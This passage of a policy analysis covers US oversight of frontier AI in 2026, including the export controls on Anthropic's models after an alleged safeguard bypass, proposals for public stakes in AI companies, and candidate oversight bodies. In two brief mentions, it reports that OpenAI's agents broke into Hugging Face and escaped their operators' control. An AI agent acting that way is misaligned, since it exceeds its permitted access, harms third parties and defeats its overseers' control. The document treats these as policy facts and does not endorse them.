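On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

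According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the alleged bypass in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to tell them about significant bypasses, provide staff and computing for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry-wide standard.

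Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). One of these, a promise of early access, closely resembles the voluntary route in the June order. But it was hardly voluntary, because Anthropic made it while its most capable public model was off the market.

### What improvisation gains and loses

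The government issued a binding letter about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. An ordinary regulation would have taken months. The speed would have been an advantage if the alleged bypass had been as dangerous as officials believed, because every day of public access would have mattered.

Officials could also act on intelligence they could not publish. The NSA had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The government had approved 111 organisations to use the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked, according to a source close to the developer.

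Fortune (2026) listed fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the restriction. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers these fears unlikely to have been a primary reason. The settlement partly supports that view, because a new classifier on Fable 5 would not stop an unsuitable organisation from using Mythos 5. But the government was still vetting Mythos 5's wider group of users when it lifted the controls, so the fears may have played some part.

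The government can follow an established procedure even when its evidence is secret. For example, a federal committee uses classified intelligence to review foreign purchases of American companies, under a statute that sets deadlines. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company, ordered to sell its American wind farm projects, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic, by contrast, received a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern.

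Developers had no standard to meet. An official told Axios that other models fell short of Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. A competitor with such a model would not have known how officials measured that level or how strong its safeguards had to be. It might have spent months preparing for one kind of attack, only to learn on launch day that officials cared about another.

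Because the administration published no reasons, outsiders could not rule out improper motives. It was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Amazon had invested in Anthropic but also developed its own models, and outsiders did not know what the other callers wanted. None of this proves bad faith, but a published finding would have let people judge the decision without guessing at motives.

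Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked who did the analysis. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model, but there is no public CAISI report that would settle the question.

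Anthropic also had little prospect of an ordinary appeal. In 2018 Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company mostly has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need their approval, so the Department of Energy had no guaranteed say.

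### Would a statutory tester have done better?

The programme in S. 2938 would probably not have prevented the dispute. Amazon reported the bypass after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic says that before the launch it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Department of Energy testers might have missed the bypass, or found it and thought it minor. If they had thought it serious, they could have warned Anthropic but not stopped the release. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, because the bill does not change export law.

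However, if a statutory tester had put the leading models through the same tests, officials could have compared the report with the results and checked within days whether the alleged bypass gave users anything new. Anthropic made that comparison itself after its models had gone offline.

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to turn access to frontier models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the process. The law would also have to cover dangers that appear after a release. Anthropic doesn't oppose giving the government such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models based on independent assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

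A possible starting point for a standard is the scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the dispute. It scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

A widely known trick that gives people nothing they couldn't get from a free model would score high on the last criterion and low on the first. A method that unlocked many new kinds of attack at the first attempt would score high on the first three. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a public body should have the final say over the scoring and the threshold for government action.

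Congress could keep most of the speed by allowing emergency suspensions that soon expire. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. Under the same limit, the government would have had to justify the Fable restriction by 26 June.

### The fear of a permanent gate

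Critics of formal powers worry that an office created for emergencies will end up reviewing every model. Sending an emergency letter takes deliberate effort, and officials risk embarrassment if it proves a mistake. A permanent office can act without an emergency. Its staff also have reason to be slow, since people will blame them if they clear a model that later helps an attacker, but few will notice the benefits lost to a delay. The Atomic Energy Commission's reviews of reactor permits also became slower in the late 1960s.

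Delay could also help foreign competitors. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that holding back the technology would leave the United States behind, while criminals would ignore export rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint. This argument is stronger for weights that anyone can download than for Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off within hours.

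Lawyers saw signs of a lasting system even in the voluntary order. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but noted that it set up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. A review becomes harder to remove once companies plan their launches around it, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

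But the improvised decision also created a form of government control over releases. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's process. A person familiar with the Fable letter had already described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime."

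A voluntary review backed by that threat is close to compulsory, but lacks the deadlines, criteria and appeals that a statute could require. Congress could also let a developer go ahead if officials missed their deadline, and could end the power on a fixed date, as S. 2938 would after seven years. An end date is a limited safeguard because Congress can extend it, as it has repeatedly done with parts of the Defense Production Act since 1950. The risk that the power becomes permanent is therefore a good argument against licensing every large model, but a much weaker one against a narrow power to suspend a particular model briefly and for stated reasons.

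### The thesis in December 2026

As Cheng and Katzke predicted, the government had not taken over any frontier AI company by December 2026. It had gained influence through separate measures, including testing agreements, the voluntary route for early access, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the October incident reporting mandate. Cheng and Katzke also expected Washington not to hold back American AI research unilaterally. The Fable letter fits this reasonably well, because it restricted the use of two models but did not stop Anthropic from training others. However, it could have kept foreign researchers away from both models. Anthropic publicly released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

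Their prediction of steady escalation has been less accurate. The government disclaimed licensing on 2 June, imposed a licence requirement on 12 June and lifted it on 30 June. In August a court struck down several measures the administration had taken against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. The Cairo Review offers a more detailed forecast, in which officials first gain information about models, then make releases conditional, then bring AI companies into military and intelligence work, and consider a takeover only if all this fails. The Fable letter belonged to the second stage, but it came while agencies were still designing the tests for the first. Officials were already using Claude in classified work, which belongs to the third.

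Several of the heavier measures on Cheng and Katzke's list, such as caps on training compute and government-appointed directors, are still only ideas. Public shareholdings, which Trump raised in early June, would test their claim that the government has little need for ownership.

The thesis is also too broad to test. The measures it covers range from ordinary contracts to the purchase of an entire company, so almost any federal action on AI seems to confirm it. Carmakers and drug companies follow strict federal rules, and few people would call them softly nationalised. The narrower claim that the government can get the final say over a release without owning the company is more useful. The government had that say over Fable 5 for 18 days, under a disputed reading of export law, and Anthropic chose to comply. The claim would have faced a harder test if a developer had kept its model online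 and gone to court.

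## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

The government took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, although it owned no shares in Anthropic. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to give the public half of every large AI company, and Trump administration officials were discussing smaller stakes with the companies. OpenAI then reportedly offered a 5% stake, and in October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to take the companies without paying for them. The four plans differ most in what the government would pay and whether its shares would give it any say over safety.

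### Half of every company, paid in shares

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company to pay a one-time tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of each class. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued more shares, including to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

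The tax would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI. These include developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, and businesses in AI data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that Tesla, Nvidia and Dell would owe the tax. A company with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

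A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, calls these lists bipartisan, but minority leaders would not draw up any of them. The bill limits each party to four of the seven seats. The commission would place directors on each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even when this cost the other shareholders money.

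Sanders's office promises that the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a product, so the commission's power over a dangerous model would depend on the directors it elected. With half of all shares, it could probably elect the whole board of an ordinary listed company, because some shareholders never vote and the commission would therefore cast more than half of the votes. *Reason* says the number of directors would be proportional to the stake, but the bill requires the commission to elect as many as its shares allow.

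OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and a trust at Anthropic have had special rights to choose directors, and if the Treasury took half of a special class of shares, either company's board could end up tied. A tied board can't dismiss a chief executive or order a model off the market, so a release would go ahead unless the company's rules required the board to approve it. As a penalty under the bill, a company that paid too little tax would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's holding to at least 60%, which would break the tie.

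Sanders emphasises above all that the public should be able to "slow it down", but another clause in the bill could prevent this. It forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. If the commission made both OpenAI and Anthropic delay their next models by six months, a court might well find that it had broken this rule. The commission could slow one company, but that would mostly help the others.

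The bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it and was still there in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass under Republican control. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and President Trump could veto a new version.

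### Stakes by agreement

When reporters asked Trump about Sanders's proposal in early June, he said that the two of them "aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Mike Dolan's Reuters column. The news outlet NOTUS had just reported that senior officials were holding preliminary talks with AI companies, including with Sam Altman of OpenAI, about the companies voluntarily giving up shares. The returns might go to public purposes or to households. The reports did not give the size of the stakes or mention any role in safety.

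In *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, Avcioglu (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman suggested giving the government 5% of OpenAI, with other leading developers giving the same share to a common fund. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. A stake that small would give the public a share of the profits but no control, unless the deal added special rights.

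The closest precedent is the chipmaker Intel, which sold the government a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion in August 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and the other $3.2 billion came from a programme called Secure Enclave. The government therefore bought the shares largely with money it had already promised to spend on Intel. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters.

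The stake has done extremely well as an investment. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts its value at up to $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion in late October 2026. That fall was more than twice what the government had paid for the stake, so it would be hard to plan a budget that relied on such gains.

Intel was also under some pressure to accept the government's stake. Trump had called for the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, a few days before Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. AI companies that depend on federal contracts and export licences would also find it hard to refuse a request for shares.

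A government can get a veto over a company's decisions without a large shareholding. In 2025 U.S. Steel gave the US government a golden share, which lets it block some corporate decisions. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block the release of new models, and would give officials a more direct say over safety than the government's 10% stake in Intel gives them over chips.

### Expropriation

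Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, and treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He added the part about payment after readers took his first version for a bailout proposal, including one who told him how much France paid when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

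In theory, his plan would give the state full control over safety. But it relies on the Defense Production Act, which no longer allows seizures. Congress could restore that power, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay compensation.

Some proposals seek control of company boards without buying or taking any shares. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan of Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, would make every frontier laboratory a public benefit corporation, legally bound to balance profit against the public interest, and would put "50%+1" of its board under democratic control.

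| Plan | Stake | Payment by the government | Say over safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | None | Through directors, with a possible tie |
| Administration's talks | Not settled | Not settled | None reported |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | None | None without special rights |
| Ackerman | Whole companies | None | Full control |
| Intel deal, for comparison | 9.9% | $8.9 billion | Not applicable; votes mostly follow the board |

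### What a controlling stake would cost

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed its first day at $97.17 a share, which made it worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI is still private. Its last completed funding round valued it at $852 billion, but Bloomberg reported in September that it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

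Half of Anthropic would cost $875 billion and half of OpenAI $700 billion, or nearly $1.6 trillion in total. Congress has recently given the Department of Energy roughly $50 billion a year, so the purchase would equal about 31 years of the department's budget. A buyer normally has to pay more than the market price for control, which would raise the cost.

The valuations are uncertain. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price* values Anthropic at $1.3 trillion at the same share price, apparently because it counts fewer shares. With that figure and OpenAI's March valuation, half of each company would still cost almost $1.1 trillion, or more than 21 years of the department's budget.

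The government would own valuable shares, so comparing the price with annual spending exaggerates the burden. Annual interest is a fairer measure. If the Treasury borrowed $1.6 trillion at 4%, it would pay about $64 billion a year, which is still more than it spends on the Department of Energy.

Sanders's share tax avoids this bill by making the existing owners pay. If investors valued Anthropic the same after the tax, each share would fall from about $97 to about $49. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders, who own about 10% of the company according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), would own about 5%.

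Shareholders would sue. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year, was a taking for which the government had to pay. The case doesn't settle the matter, because the raisin programme was not a tax and Congress has wide power to tax. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and opponents would argue that a tax of half a company is direct because it falls on ownership, although the bill calls it an excise on AI activity. The Court did not rule on taxes on wealth in *Moore v. United States* (2024). If the takings argument succeeded, the government would owe compensation, which would bring back the trillion-dollar cost.

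The fund would also have trouble paying the dividend that Sanders promises. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and 5% of that is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. *Reason* objects that the tax would depress the companies' value. The payments also must not force the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would have to come from company dividends, which go to all shareholders. For the fund to receive 5% of the value of its Anthropic stake, or about $44 billion, Anthropic would have to pay out about $88 billion in total. Its annualised revenue in July was around $65 billion, and it does not yet make a profit.

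### The case that state control slows discovery

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the fullest argument against all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which model design or product will work, so many companies try different ideas and customers choose among them. Under public ownership, he argues, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support before anyone had the evidence that competition produces. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* likewise predicts that Sanders's bill would slow innovation.

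Thierer applies this to small public stakes as well as full public ownership. He thinks both rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, and he would prefer broad taxes or general regulations. He told *Reason* that the Sanders bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism".

Government stakes could also protect established companies. If the government owned 5% of each leading developer, it would lose money when a newcomer took their customers, so an official choosing a chatbot for federal agencies would have a financial reason to avoid the newcomer. Sanders's bill, by contrast, would exempt a start-up from the tax until its AI sales reached $200 million. Its owners would then lose half the company, so some would probably keep sales just below the threshold or sell to a competitor.

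Most of the research on state-owned companies supports Thierer. In *From State to Market*, a 2001 survey of the evidence, the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter concluded that private companies are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. France's Minitel shows how this can happen in communications. From 1982 the state telephone monopoly gave households free terminals, and millions of people were soon using them to check bank accounts and book trains, years before the web existed. But the monopoly controlled the network's design and charges, and France was later slow to adopt the internet.

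This evidence concerns companies that the state controlled, so it is much weaker against a passive stake like the government's in Intel, where managers still make the decisions. Intel's shares have more than quadrupled since the government bought in. The boom in AI chips may explain most of the rise, but the stake clearly did not deter private investors.

Thierer also fears for free speech, and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has warned against "Central Government AI". The danger grows as the government gains more votes in the companies. Directors chosen by a political commission could press the companies to make every leading chatbot describe the government's record favourably, and users would find it hard to prove. Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes, but those records would not include a director's phone call to the head of a product team.

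### Would the researchers leave?

Public ownership could also lead employees to leave the companies. HeadTopics reports that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares at the offering price of $83, an average of about $44 million each. A 50% share tax would cost them around $116 billion.

It would also make future stock compensation more expensive. To give a researcher $1 million in new shares, the company would have to issue another $1 million to the Treasury, so the other owners would give up twice as much of the company for the same pay. Anthropic could pay cash instead, but it is already spending heavily on computing.

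Every large American developer would owe the tax, so researchers who wanted to avoid it would have few options beyond joining a start-up below the threshold or moving abroad. The bill has rules to stop companies from escaping the tax by reincorporating overseas, but these rules don't apply to people. Losing a few dozen key researchers could matter if they took their methods to a foreign competitor.

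Shares may do less to keep staff than these sums suggest. HeadTopics cites an estimate by Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, that about 2,800 people at Anthropic hold at least $10 million in shares. They can afford to leave no matter who owns the company. Some staff leave because they think the work is dangerous. Ackerman recounts that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". An owner that put safety above profit might keep people like him, though one resignation is little evidence of what the other 5,300 staff would do.

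The risk of employees leaving depends heavily on the plan. A passive 5% government stake would reduce each employee's holding by about 5% and leave their work unchanged. Under Ackerman's plan, employees would lose all their shares and the government would become their employer, so many would probably leave.

### Why Beijing steers and does not seize

China's Communist Party faces few legal obstacles to taking over companies, yet it has left most of the country's leading AI developers privately owned. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund. The state has other means of control. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Since 2023 companies have had to register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. The state also directs money through investment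 funds and public contracts.

Officials in Beijing have not published their reasons for not taking over AI companies, but they would gain little from ownership. They can already block a product or have an executive detained. If they took over the companies, they would have to run them, and would lose much of the competition that produced DeepSeek. They also know that heavy pressure can do economic damage. A campaign against technology companies that began in late 2020 wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value, and officials later courted the same companies as the economy slowed. In February 2025 Xi Jinping received leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder.

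Thierer could cite this as evidence that even a communist government sees the value of private discovery. But the Chinese case counts against his broader claim that government control stagnates markets, because Chinese developers work under much tighter political control than American ones and, by IAPS's estimate, are only about seven or eight months behind the frontier. A shortage of advanced chips may account for much of that gap. The Chinese case also suggests that a government needs far less than Sanders's 50% stake to have a say in what companies do. Chinese officials with a 1% stake, a board seat and a licensing power can get their way, partly because companies there can't expect much help from the courts.

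### Public money, and developers who want to slow down

Defenders of public ownership answer that governments have often been good at discovery. The Pentagon paid for the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet, and the military built the Global Positioning System (GPS). The government still owns and runs the GPS satellites, and thousands of private companies have built products that use the signal.

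These examples show that the state can create a technology when no market for it exists. They are a better argument for public research at the national laboratories than for taking half of Anthropic, which already has investors, customers and competitors. GPS is also a single service that changes slowly, whereas AI companies replace their main products within months.

In his bill, Sanders calls AI a public resource because companies trained it on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced. He compares his proposed fund with those of Norway and Alaska. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that those funds invest money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders has a good case that the people whose work trained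 the models deserve some payment, but his argument doesn't explain why the right amount is half, or why a company that makes chips or robots should pay it.

The best reply to Thierer is that slower discovery may now be an advantage. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed, as the news agency ANI reported. If the heads of the leading companies think development is moving too fast, the fact that public ownership would slow it is not enough reason to reject public ownership.

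But bureaucracy would delay medical tools and safety research along with dangerous models, while a rule about particular capabilities could avoid affecting most medical and safety work. Amodei also asked for outside evaluators and coordination between companies and governments, neither of which requires state ownership.

Owning shares might not make it much easier to slow AI development. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing from partners such as Amazon and Google. It needs fast-growing sales to pay for this. Sanders's commission would take over half the company with these commitments in place, and it would have to consider solvency as well as safety. The bill forbids it to use the fund to rescue a failing company. If its directors tried to hold back a profitable model for a year, they might have to choose between releasing it early and letting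 the company default.

### A government that profits from what it restrains

A government that held shares in AI companies would have a conflict of interest like the old Atomic Energy Commission's, and would also profit from the companies' growth. DeHaven told CBS News that such a government would be like a referee with a personal stake in the teams. He notes that the government also buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute them.

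The potential losses would be large enough to influence officials' decisions. Suppose officials discovered a serious danger in Anthropic's best model and expected banning the model to cut the company's share price by 10%. At the first-day closing price, a 5% stake would lose almost $9 billion. A 50% stake would lose almost $88 billion, well over the Department of Energy's annual budget.

Sanders's dividend would extend this interest to every voter. If a safety rule reduced the fund's value by 10%, each person's payment would eventually fall by about $100 a year. Alaskans have strongly defended such payments. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the state's oil dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger dividends. Federal officials who wanted to restrain AI would face similar anger in all 50 states.

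Supporters can answer that the government already takes 21% of AI companies' profits in tax, and nobody concludes from this that it can't regulate business. This is a fair point, but the tax is collected from every industry, and only when a company makes a profit. A shareholding, by contrast, can gain or lose value on the day officials announce a decision, and any loss is tied to a specific company.

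The present administration's stakes show the problem on a smaller scale. The Cato Institute counts 41 companies in which the government now holds stakes, and Congress did not vote on the programme. Trump has said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, whose sales to China depend on export licences from the same government. He also personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

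Any stake would outlast the officials who negotiated it. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use the holdings for their own aims after the 2028 election. A company that accepted the government as a passive shareholder under Trump might face a later president who wanted voting rights, or who used other federal powers to get the same result.

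Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the shares and the power to block a model to separate bodies. An independent fund could hold non-voting shares and pay the public a dividend from the gains. An agency with no shares in the companies and no income from them could then decide on releases, perhaps within the separate AI department that Sanders later proposed. Some conflict would remain because the president and Congress would still set the agency's budget and voters would still receive the dividend. But an official who held back a dangerous model would not be responsible for the fund's losses.

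## Proposals to place oversight in other bodies

An agency that decides on releases should ideally neither own shares in the AI companies nor partner with them. This counts against the Department of Energy while it runs the Genesis Mission, which makes it their partner. The other candidates are the Department of Commerce, a new cabinet department, the intelligence agencies, and private evaluators working inside the companies.

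### A testing office in the Department of Commerce

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Developers of frontier models would have to disclose details of each model, plan for severe dangers, report serious incidents and accept outside review, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. These duties would depend on the developer's size.

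Private organisations licensed by the government would do the reviewing. The bill sets a single standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets the reviewers choose and improve their own methods. The government could revoke the licence of a reviewer whose work was poor. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model and campaigns for it, argues that competing reviewers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. The reviewers could also pay testers more than the civil service does.

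But private reviewers may want to please the companies they review. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and approved the accounts of a business that collapsed the next year. The threat of losing a licence is also weak when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict reviewer's clients have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a lenient reviewer's have a 2% chance. Over ten years, the strict reviewer would have about a 90% chance of a record with no catastrophes and the lenient one about an 82% chance, so it would be hard to tell them apart by their records.

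The government would therefore need its own skilled staff to repeat some of the reviewers' tests and study near misses. The June draft that led to the bill would have established CAISI in law and given it ten times its present budget. It would also have had the Department of Energy help run AI testbeds, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The department's weapons experts could contribute this way without taking charge.

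The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that S. 2938 does not give the Secretary of Energy. This condition is hard to meet. If testers found that a half-trained model could help someone design a pathogen, its developer could argue that no catastrophe was imminent because nobody outside the company could use the model. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems earlier.

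The power would belong to the same official who sent Anthropic the Fable letter in June. Under the Frontier Act he would have had a standard to meet, but a Secretary who couldn't meet it might turn to export controls again. Commerce also has a conflict of interest, since its mission includes promoting American business.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The Senate bill also lacks such rules.

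### Federal rules in place of state ones

The June draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Saxena reported.

OpenAI published a framework for federal law in early June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified the limits on state law far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. The institute also noted that policymakers, not OpenAI, would have to build much of what was missing. A federal act can override state laws the day it takes effect, but licensing competent assessors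 takes time. If that took two years, a three-year ban on state laws would leave the public with only one year of working federal oversight before the ban came up for renewal.

On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence, defined relative to human abilities and adjustable over time. A developer would have to show that suitable safeguards were in place before crossing the next limit. They suggested perplexity as one measure among several, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which summarised an Axios report.

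Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicted the text better would have a lower perplexity. Assessors could calculate perplexity for any model with little computation, but the result depends on the text they choose and how the model divides it into tokens. Further training can also make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business and has published similar measurements, said that perplexity was not enough on its own.

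### A ban and a new department

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a more drastic bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. When Amodei published a plan to slow development in November, Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

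A ban would still need someone to test models and decide which ones it covered. The article also describes the target as systems that can exceed human capabilities, which is a different criterion from Casar's. Chess programs have exceeded human ability for decades without endangering anyone, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their operators' control without exceeding people at most tasks. Developers would also need to know before training whether the model was likely to be illegal, and nobody can yet predict a model's abilities that precisely.

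Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, his dispute with Casar is mainly about whether other countries would join and how to verify compliance. If not, they disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

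The Secretary of a department devoted to AI would not also have to oversee power stations or fisheries. The department might still both promote and regulate the technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power, unless Congress assigned promotion to another body.

An AI department would also have to find staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, because its regulators moved over from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also took over work from existing agencies, but it had to hire many of its own staff and opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. An AI department would probably take at least a year too, since the federal government has few experienced AI testers to transfer.

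### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has chosen arrangements that don't need Congress. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding.

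An auditor with good access could learn things that no government tester now sees, and a board committee would find it harder to ignore a written warning than a rumour. But a company can leave the Accord, or keep the auditor away from an embarrassing project, without breaking any law. If even one company did this, the others would feel pressure to follow. Amodei signed for Anthropic and has since argued that only legislation can make everyone comply, as Portfolio reported.

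In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report, which puts its deadline around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the Department of Energy's intelligence office and the NSA, which decides which models the June order covers. He could bring together secret evidence about Chinese laboratories, theft of model weights and cyberattacks more easily than a Secretary of Commerce.

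Only a law can give the Force the power to block models. The Force is also the least suitable of these bodies for reassuring the public. The president can dismiss its leader at any time, the leader works mostly in secret, and intelligence agencies may want to use abilities that a safety tester would restrict, such as an unusual skill at breaking into foreign networks.

### Examiners inside the companies

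Amodei's proposal depends more on where its evaluators are placed than on which department is in charge. In September 2026 he called for companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, citing bank supervision as a precedent. He developed this into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November.

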